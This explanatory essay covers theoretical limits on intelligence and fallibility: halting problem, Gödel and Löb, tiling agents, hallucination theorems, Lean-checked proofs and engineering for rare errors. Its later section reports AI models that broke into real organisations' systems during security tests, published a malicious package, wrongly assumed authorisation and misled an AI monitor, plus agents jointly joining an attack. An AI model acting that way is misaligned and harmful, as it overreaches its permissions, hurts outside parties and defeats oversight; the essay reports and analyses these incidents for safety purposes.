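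*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what AI could do but argues that AI could still outsmart humanity. In a LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one commenter suggests that a capable AI would choose plans that don't rely on impossible predictions. A pinball player, for example, only has to predict where the ball will be when it next reaches the flippers, not its path over 12 bounces. Chaos therefore limits a mind much less if it can intervene as well as forecast.

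### Missing facts and unwinnable games

Some facts can't be worked out from what a mind already knows. Suppose exactly one of a million chemicals cures a disease, nothing is known about which one, and a single test can show whether any chosen group contains the cure. Testing one chemical at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average. A more intelligent strategy, testing half of the remaining chemicals each time, takes only 20, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. No amount of extra intelligence can guarantee an answer with fewer tests, because a yes-or-no result can't always rule out more than half of the possibilities.

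Tests also take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who choose the best available hypothesis some of the time and choose at random otherwise. A test takes the same time however intelligent the researcher is. A researcher who chooses the best hypothesis 90 per cent of the time can make discoveries at most nine times as fast as one who does so 10 per cent of the time. Even a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis needed about 900 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with about 9 when each took one.

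The ninefold cap assumes a figure of 10 per cent for the weaker researcher. At 0.1 per cent, the cap would be 900-fold. Nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale. Luuk's simulated researchers also can't design tests that answer several questions at once. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields allow much faster trial and error, so fixed testing times limit AI research less than drug development.

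Even a mind that knows all the relevant facts can fail. Suppose two players take turns to remove one, two or three matches from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last match wins. The second player can always win by leaving a multiple of four after each turn, so a child who knows this trick will beat any superintelligence that goes first. Similarly, a buyer who can pay at most £80 can't make a deal with a seller who won't accept less than £100. A clever buyer might find more money or change the seller's mind, but skill can't guarantee either.

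### How much better software could get

Forethought has tried to estimate how far software improvements could go. Davidson and Houlden start from AI that can fully automate AI research and estimate, in two steps, that its training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient.

One estimate starts by comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. A human brain performs an estimated 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. An AI that took 10²⁸ operations to train would be 4 orders of magnitude less efficient. Both figures are uncertain, so the estimated gap ranges from 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

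They then list ways to improve on human learning:

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from more data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Using better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Removing the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3 to 10 times |
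| Using a better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Improving coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because they may have counted some gains twice. Adding the 2 to 6 from the first step gives the total of 6 to 16. Effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, had been growing about tenfold a year, so they treat that total as 6 to 16 years of progress.

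They admit that the second step involves a fair amount of guesswork. The largest item on the list applies a rule for language models to the brain. By that rule, a model needs about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number, but the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data. The brain may follow a different rule. The first step depends heavily on how much computation training the AI requires. If 10²⁶ operations were enough, the central estimate of the gap with human learning would be only 2 orders of magnitude. The figure for human learning also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual started learning.

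The computing power needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, which is less than 3 orders of magnitude, so even the low end of Forethought's range is far beyond any gain researchers have observed.

### Hall's universality threshold

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether there is a level of capability above which a learning system can improve itself without limit. Computers have a similar threshold. A pocket calculator can do only a fixed set of tasks, but a universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Hall calls the equivalent ability to learn "universality."

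Being able to build an equal isn't enough to pass this threshold. If people built an AI as intelligent as themselves, it could build another at the same level, and this could continue forever without any improvement. Speed isn't enough either. Hall calculates that a human-level AI running at a thousand times human speed could read a book in a second, but it might only reach the limits of human understanding sooner.

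Hall gives three main reasons to doubt that universality is possible. First, no known animal or person improves without limit, and chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. Second, early learning programs such as AM and Eurisko started well and then stopped making progress. Third, a system that learns quickly relies on strong built-in assumptions, which limit what else it can learn.

Hall nevertheless concludes that universality is possible, mainly because of science. Individual scientists die and get stuck in their ways, but the scientific community can replace its assumptions and keep learning. If people can build a human-level AI, they can also build a community of AI scientists. This answers the problem of built-in assumptions well, since members of a community can try different ones. But science has existed for only a few centuries, so its success is weak evidence that it has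 no limit. Chen and colleagues also cite a result that, under its assumptions, a system can't move beyond its current class of computation by revising itself, no matter how many times it does so.

A mind above Hall's threshold could be universal and still face physical limits on what it can do in practice, because it would need energy, memory and time. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes a hypothetical ant that might come to understand human civilisation if it had billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks, but no such ant will ever exist.

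Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than many people feared because it would require a community of AI scientists. That reason is weaker now that a company can run many thousands of copies of one model, although copies that share the same assumptions may be a poor substitute for a varied community. Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming was one of the first skills that AI learned well.

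### The distance to the ceiling

A limit on performance keeps progress modest only if it is close to what people can already do. A careful person can play noughts and crosses perfectly. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports a route through 1.9 million cities around the world that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, so even a superintelligence could barely shorten it.

The ceiling on AI research is probably much higher. At the low end of Forethought's range, training would become a million times as efficient. If every 2.7-fold gain kept adding about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a millionfold gain would add about 90 points, more than five times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute might allow a thousand times as many AI workers, each thinking four times as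 fast and significantly more capable. Nobody knows whether either relationship would hold over such a large increase.

An AI system could improve greatly overall even if each of its parts could improve only a little. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) identifies about 30 parts of an AI system and its resources that could improve, each with diminishing returns. If every part improved by only 10 per cent before reaching its limit, and the gains multiplied, the system would become about 17 times better. Turchin also argues that the upper limit on intelligence must be well above any individual's level, since humanity as a whole can solve problems that no one person can.

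A distant physical limit doesn't guarantee rapid progress, however. Most airliners still fly at about the same speed as in the 1960s, less than a millionth of the speed of light, because air resistance and fuel costs limit them to speeds far below the limit set by relativity.

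## Why no intelligence can be infallible

A system can make mistakes at any level of capability, whether or not there is a ceiling on how capable it can become. Infallibility is easy in a small domain, as the noughts-and-crosses program with a complete table shows. It is also easy for a program that answers "I don't know" to everything. The claim that no intelligence can be infallible is therefore about systems that answer a wide range of questions. Philosophers and mathematicians have given several arguments for this claim, but under many of them a system could still avoid errors by declining to answer.

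### Learning from examples

If you mark some points on the edge of a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines divide the circle into regions. One point gives 1 region, two give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. Six points give at most 31, not 32.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that any prediction about things nobody has observed assumes that they resemble things people have observed. Logic doesn't guarantee this resemblance, because nature could change without contradiction. Past success doesn't guarantee it either, because expecting that success to continue relies on the same assumption. So no amount of evidence can make a prediction certain. This doesn't mean that predictions are usually wrong, or that all are equally reasonable.

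David Wolpert proved a related result about machine learning in 1996, known as the "no free lunch" theorem. If every possible world counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same average error on cases they haven't seen. Suppose a learner has seen seven of ten balls, all black, and has to predict whether each of the other three is black or white. If all eight possible colourings count equally, predicting three black balls gets 1.5 right on average, and so does every other prediction. Wolpert and William Macready published a similar result for search algorithms in 1997.

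The assumption that every world counts equally is strong, because most of those worlds contain no patterns. In a world with patterns, some learners do far better than others. The theorem shows that a learner's success depends on built-in assumptions that suit its world, and past data can't prove that they will keep suiting it. An AI scientist could therefore be excellent at learning about this universe but have no guarantee that its next prediction is right.

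### Programs that predict other programs

Even short computer programs can be hard to predict, although their code contains every relevant fact. Consider a program that starts with any positive whole number. If the number is even, the program halves it, and if it is odd, the program triples it and adds 1. It repeats this until it reaches 1, then stops. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops for every starting number. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) notes that extensive testing has found no exception. Running the program can show that it stops, but while it is still running, nobody can tell from that alone whether it will stop later.

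Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this kind of question correctly in every case. The proof of this result, called the halting problem, runs as follows:

1. Suppose someone has written a program, Tester, that reads the code of any program and always answers correctly whether it stops or runs for ever.
2. Write a second program, Contrary, that runs Tester on Contrary's own code. This is possible because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own code.
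3. If Tester answers "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Tester gives any other answer, Contrary stops.
4. So if Tester answers "stops", Contrary runs for ever, and if Tester answers "runs for ever", Contrary stops. Tester is wrong either way, which contradicts the first step.

No single program can correctly tell whether every program stops, but this doesn't show that there is a program no tester can judge correctly. If Tester answers "runs for ever", Contrary stops, and a different tester could correctly answer "stops". A tester can also avoid error by answering "I don't know".

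Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a large enough computer could always find out which. But even 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from stopping to other kinds of behaviour. Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program will ever delete a file. Take any program, run it in a simulation where it can't reach real files, and add an instruction to delete a file when the simulation ends. The combined program deletes a file only if the original stops, so the perfect test would solve the halting problem. Rice proved that a perfect test for any other property of a program's behaviour would do the same, as long as some programs have that property and others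 lack it.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. This rules out a perfect test for every possible successor to an AI system. But a laboratory only needs to judge the successors it is considering, and it can choose designs that are easy to judge. Engineers already prove that particular programs behave correctly, usually by writing them in a way that makes a proof possible. A cautious laboratory could reject every change it can't verify, though it would lose some good changes.

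### Why a reasoner can't vouch for itself

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 are about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for proving things from them. A version of the first theorem follows from the fact that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a formal system proves only true statements and can prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it doesn't. A computer could then solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until it found the answer for any given program. So for any system that proves only true statements, there must be a program that runs for ever although the system can't prove that it does.

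In its usual modern form, the first theorem requires only that the system is consistent (never proves both a statement and its opposite), includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer can list. Any such system has some statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. This is a gap in what the system can prove, not a mistake. The second theorem is that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

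Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits what the system can prove about its own proofs. If the system can prove "if P is provable here, then P is true", it can also prove P. So it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, unless it can prove every statement, including false ones. For example, let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Proving "if 0 = 1 is provable here, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

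Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied what this means for an AI that builds its successor. Imagine an agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. It can't examine every future action in advance, so it has to reason in general terms:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
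2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

Löb's theorem rules out the second step because the successor uses the same proof system as the agent. The agent therefore can't approve such a successor. It could approve one with a weaker proof system if its own system can prove the weaker one reliable. But that successor could approve only one with a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

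Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) gets a basic version to work by having the agent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome. Demski works on the problem because an AI designed with safeguards must also have no motive to remove them later.

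The obstacle affects agents that accept only proof. People make plans that depend on their own future judgement without proving that it will be sound, and an AI could do the same using tests and probabilities. This leaves some chance of error, and errors can build up from one version to the next.

### Accurate, trusted and as good as a person

A program like Contrary is also at the centre of a recent result about AI and people. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), the computer scientists Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They originally wrote of safety, trust and generality. Their definitions are much stricter than everyday usage:

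- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "I don't know". One wrong answer in a billion would disqualify it.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. Failing on a single one would disqualify it.

The proof uses a version of Contrary that consults the AI system instead of Tester. If the system is accurate, it can't answer "stops", because Contrary would then run for ever. People who trust the system can therefore prove that Contrary stops, although the system itself can't give that answer.

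Someone could build the answer into an improved system, but that system would have its own Contrary. The same is true of every successor in a self-improvement loop, however capable it becomes. The loop can continue without limit, but it never produces a system that satisfies all three definitions.

The gap may consist of only one strange puzzle, though, and the users' proof depends on assuming that the system is accurate. People also fail similar tests. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds surpass machines. C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, and few people would conclude from this that he lacked human-level reasoning.

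Panigrahy and Sharan also prove versions with weaker assumptions. One concerns whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps, which anyone could find out by running it. An accurate, trusted system will always need nearly that many steps to answer in some case where its users have a short proof of the answer. In another version, the system gives probabilities that need to be right only to within 25 percentage points, instead of perfectly accurate answers. Even then, if the system always finishes its calculation, it never gives an answer about some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that all these results concern the worst case, and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

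### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models make mistakes on much more ordinary questions. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that some errors of this kind follow from the way models learn. Their result is about calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on 30 per cent of those days. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make it calibrated. A model that has been through only this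 stage is called a base model.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all correct, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once. In 1953 I. J. Good published Turing's method for estimating the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. The estimate is the share of statements about people who appear only once, here 20 per cent. A model that imitates the source will write about unfamiliar people just as often. It can't know their birthdays, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so about a fifth of its birthday statements will be false. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on this much data, the theorem of Kalai and colleagues guarantees with 99 per cent probability that at least 18 per cent will be false.

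This argument applies to facts that follow no pattern. For other kinds of error, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a model has to sort statements, half of them true and half false. Under their assumptions, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least roughly twice the share it would sort wrongly. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones therefore can't write only true ones.

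A model could avoid false statements by repeating only what it has read, but it would discover nothing. *Innovation* (2026) quantifies this trade-off. Suppose that at most one in 1,000 of the statements missing from the training data is true, and that nothing distinguishes the true ones from the rest. Then there is at least a 90 per cent chance that at least 99 per cent of the new statements a model produces are false. This bound does not apply to a research system that can work out or test which new statements are true, just as it does not apply to a calculator, which can work out the sum of numbers it has never added before.

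Sticking to what it knows doesn't always keep an intelligence from making mistakes either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an abstract task in which a program sees examples of an unknown language and must produce more. For some collections of possible languages, no program can get its error rate below a certain level, however small a part of the language it tries to cover.

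A model can avoid many errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and decline all others. They conclude that false statements are inevitable only for base models. Later training can teach a model to admit uncertainty, although the model may then no longer be calibrated in the sense their theorem requires.

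Models still guess partly because tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that is 25 per cent sure gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling models the penalty for errors in advance. With a penalty of 9 points, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 90 per cent sure, and a model that is 80 per cent sure would lose one point on average by answering.

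### Very low error rates

None of these arguments shows that a system must make mistakes often. The halting theorem guarantees that every tester gives a wrong answer or no answer for at least one program, but such programs might almost never come up in practice.

Computers already use methods that are fallible in theory but almost never fail. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, checks whether a large number is prime. Each round uses a random choice, and a number that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing. After 50 rounds, the chance that such a number has passed them all is less than one in 10³⁰, so a fault in the computer is a much greater worry. Repeating the test works because the random choices are independent, whereas several AI reviewers may all miss the same mistake.

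A fallible system can also be far better than any person. Developers still improve the chess program Stockfish every year, so earlier versions can't have played perfectly. Even so, the best human players have had no realistic chance against the strongest programs for well over a decade.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

The nearest thing to infallible output from AI is a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge published no conventional paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean.

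A proof in Lean spells out every step in a formal language. A relatively small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so an AI can make thousands of failed attempts and still produce a reliable result. AI has also made such proofs much faster to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human labour. Anthropic's system wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

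A day after Alpöge released the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted it. A result like this could still be wrong because of an error in the formal statement, the checker or the axioms.

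Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would see the problem at once, but some statements are much harder to check. One statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many written by AI, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who had checked all the important ones.

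Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the formal statement isn't the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it was.

The formal proof may also differ from the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't match its written proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language in general is harder than the halting problem. If the formal statement is right, a mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem, but the written argument may still contain an error because Lean checked only the formal proof. The Riemann proof avoids most of this problem because it has no written version,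 and it uses a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already examined.

The checker can also contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel failed to check part of a definition, and the false proof relied on that gap. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. An older version of a second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the proof because of a different bug.

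De Moura takes this as evidence that a second checker still helps, since the false proof needed two separate bugs. Machine Logic gives this less weight and reports no known case where an independent checker caught an error of this kind after a kernel had missed it. Two checkers with unrelated bugs are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident, but an AI trying to get past both can search for a proof that exploits both bugs. Breitner (2026, *Riemann con leche*) has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unasked.

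Lean's developers responded by proving that a checker works. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also contain bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same method. The Riemann proof passed both versions.

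The last source of error is the axioms. The example settings for Lean's comparison tool allow a proof to use three axioms, including the axiom of choice. Con-leche's proof also assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A stronger system could prove it, but that system's consistency would raise the same problem.

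Axioms that look obvious have failed before. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. This contradiction forced mathematicians to replace their rules for forming sets. As Hales explains, both modern set theory and type theory, on which Lean is based, began as ways to avoid the contradiction. Mathematicians have used the newer axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction. That is excellent evidence, but it comes from past experience, so it is open to Hume's objection.

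An error in the Riemann proof is now extremely unlikely, but the same method doesn't extend easily to questions about the world. Lean could check a proof that a bridge will stand if its steel has a certain strength, but only a test of the steel can show whether it is that strong.

### Knowledge that grows while remaining fallible

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that science can make progress without certainty. No number of observations can prove a universal law, but a single counterexample can contradict one. Popper concluded that knowledge grows when people propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. A theory that survives these attempts is better tested, but never certain.

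Newton's theory of gravity, for example, was slightly wrong, but astronomers learned an enormous amount with it for more than two centuries. They found that Mercury's orbit turns faster than the theory predicts, by 43 seconds of arc (about a hundredth of a degree) per century, and Einstein's theory explained the difference in 1915. Refutations are fallible too. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the cause was an undiscovered planet, Neptune, rather than a fault in the theory.

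Mathematics has an exact example of growth that never becomes complete. If a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, we can add its consistency as a new axiom. The new system can prove more than the old one, but it relies on an axiom that the old one couldn't prove, and it can't prove its own consistency either. The process can therefore be repeated forever. Turing studied sequences of this kind in 1939.

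The physicist David Deutsch builds on Popper's view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that every solution creates new problems, but that with the right knowledge, all of them can be solved and anything the laws of physics allow can be achieved. On this view, knowledge can grow without limit even though people, and any AI that creates explanations as they do, will always make mistakes.

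The second half of Deutsch's view has much stronger support than the first. Hume's argument shows that knowledge of the world can't be certain, but not that every problem can be solved. Deutsch replies that believing in a barrier beyond which explanation fails is no better than believing in the supernatural. But a mind with limited memory and energy could run out of room for new explanations without any supernatural cause. Even if Deutsch is right, his argument is about what is possible, not how fast knowledge will grow.

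## Whether fallibility should govern how AI is developed

If every intelligence makes mistakes, it seems to follow that developers should plan for mistakes instead of hoping to rule them out. Written out as steps, the argument runs:

1. Any AI system that answers a wide range of questions will sometimes be wrong.
2. Any overseer, whether a person, a test or another AI system, will sometimes miss an error.
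3. So nobody can guarantee that every harmful error will be caught.
4. An error does lasting harm only if nobody finds and reverses it in time.
5. So safety must rest on finding and reversing errors before they do lasting harm.

The last step is weak because the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that harmful errors will get through often. A developer might make them so rare that correction hardly matters, or keep the system away from work where a mistake could do harm. The conclusion also depends on people being able to reverse the errors they find.

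Five rules for developers seem to follow from the argument, but each needs a further premise that fallibility alone doesn't supply.

| Rule | Purpose | Further premise |
|---|---|---|
| Release a system to a few users before many | Errors appear while they can affect only a few people | Early use resembles later use |
| Check outputs against something external, such as an experiment | The check catches errors the system can't detect itself | The check doesn't fail in the same cases as the system |
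| Have outsiders review the developer's safety claims | Reviewers catch what the developer overlooks or plays down | Reviewers see enough of the evidence |
| Keep the ability to return to an earlier version | The developer can undo a bad change | The damage hasn't spread, and the means of going back still works |
| Limit irreversible actions | Errors stay correctable | People can tell in advance which actions are irreversible |

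Independent review depends on the company's cooperation. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. If a company refused such access, reviewers would have little to check.

### Rate, size, detection and reversal

Nobody can prove that a bridge will never fall or that an aircraft will never crash, but people still build and use both. Every technology is fallible, so fallibility alone can't show which ones need special caution. The need for caution depends on how often errors happen, how much harm each one does, how likely people are to notice it in time, and whether they can undo it.

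Suppose an AI translator makes 1,000 serious mistakes a year. Its users catch 99 per cent of them in time, and the other ten cost £100 each, or £1,000 a year in total. An AI system that runs a chemical plant makes one serious mistake a century, but nobody can reverse it and it costs £1 billion, or £10 million a year on average. The second system makes mistakes 100,000 times less often, but they cost 10,000 times as much per year.

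Air travel became safe partly because the industry survives each crash and can learn from it. Investigators look for the cause, and airlines can then fix the same fault in other aircraft. The same approach works for AI if its failures are also limited in size and easy to notice.

### Confident errors in Anthropic's security tests

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. It reported three incidents in July and a fourth in September, when it published a detailed assessment. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

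In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation.

The model could recognise the evidence against this belief. Other copies of Mythos 5 judged 79 per cent of its tool outputs to be signs of a real system when researchers showed them the outputs one at a time. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in its reasoning at only about 1 per cent of its steps. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with a reminder to stay within the exercise. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent if it came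 three steps earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that its actions weren't permitted. Nobody was there to ask that second question when the model acted, though it would probably have exposed the error.

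The overseers also made mistakes, as expected from the second step of the argument. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed how serious the problem was. In July the company attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, and it later said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. An AI monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent when that reasoning was removed.

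In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but another set-up mistake kept the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a machine that belonged to someone else.

The rate of such failures depends on which runs one counts. The four incidents involved seven runs, and Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others, which gives a rate of one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts probably came from runs that couldn't reach the internet, so this figure is a poor guide to what the models do when they can. The damage was fairly small. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages to inspect them. But personal data was also copied, which nobody can undo.

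Anthropic thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That safeguard would have worked even though both the models and the monitor were wrong. This is a good reason to limit what a system can do as well as try to improve its judgement.

### How many tests a low error rate needs

A developer who relies on errors being rare has to show that they are. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million, the developer needs a test long enough that a system with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would complete it without failing only 5 per cent of the time. Solving 0.999999ⁿ = 0.05 gives about three million trials. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million.

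A program that answers in a second can easily complete three million trials, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. At ten hours each, three million runs would take 125 days with 10,000 copies running at once. If the laboratory replaced its model every 30 days, each version could complete only 720,000 runs. Even if none failed, those runs would rule out only failure rates above about one in 240,000.

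Test results from one version of a model may not apply to the next, because further training can change how the model behaves. In a simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 per cent. The next change might be for the worse. Tests of an old version are still useful evidence to the extent that the new one is similar, but they can't measure that similarity.

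Small samples can also hide a change for the worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on more tasks that teach a model to respect limits. The version trained on fewer of these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it more useful, so the company chose it. Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake.

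The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution. Three million runs of more familiar exercises might not have revealed how Mythos 5 would behave in this one. For harms as large as the chemical plant's, a developer therefore needs safeguards beyond a clean test record, such as physical limits on what the system can do.

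### Many copies with the same fault

Developers often use defence in depth, combining several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Like repeated tests in a self-improvement loop, safeguards work best together if they fail independently, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains. If they do, three safeguards that each miss 10 per cent of errors let only 0.1 per cent through. But if all three miss the same 2 per cent of errors, at least 2 per cent get through, or 20 times as many. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning was also a Claude model, so the two may have shared weaknesses.

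The same problem affects the workers. Suppose 1,000 people answer the same question, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong. About ten will be wrong, and the other 990 or so can correct them. If 1,000 copies of one model answer instead, and they always succeed or fail together, the average number of wrong answers per question is still ten. But on about one question in 100, every copy will be wrong and none can correct the others.

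Real copies fall somewhere in between. Salvaggio points out that AI agents lack diversity because they are many instances of the same training. In the incident with Opus 4.7, all four separate runs mistook the same real company for the fictional target. For the testing arithmetic, those runs are closer to one trial than to four. Agents can also influence one another. In an incident at OpenAI, about 700 of some 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated took part in the same attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

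Copies don't always act alike, though. An unreleased Claude model involved in another of the incidents ended its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most replays. One advantage of a shared fault is that the developer can correct it in every copy with a single update, although a bad update reaches every copy just as quickly.

### Resilience and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because attackers can exploit the same weakness in many products if they all depend on one model. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares this danger to the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the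 damage from failures and recover from them.

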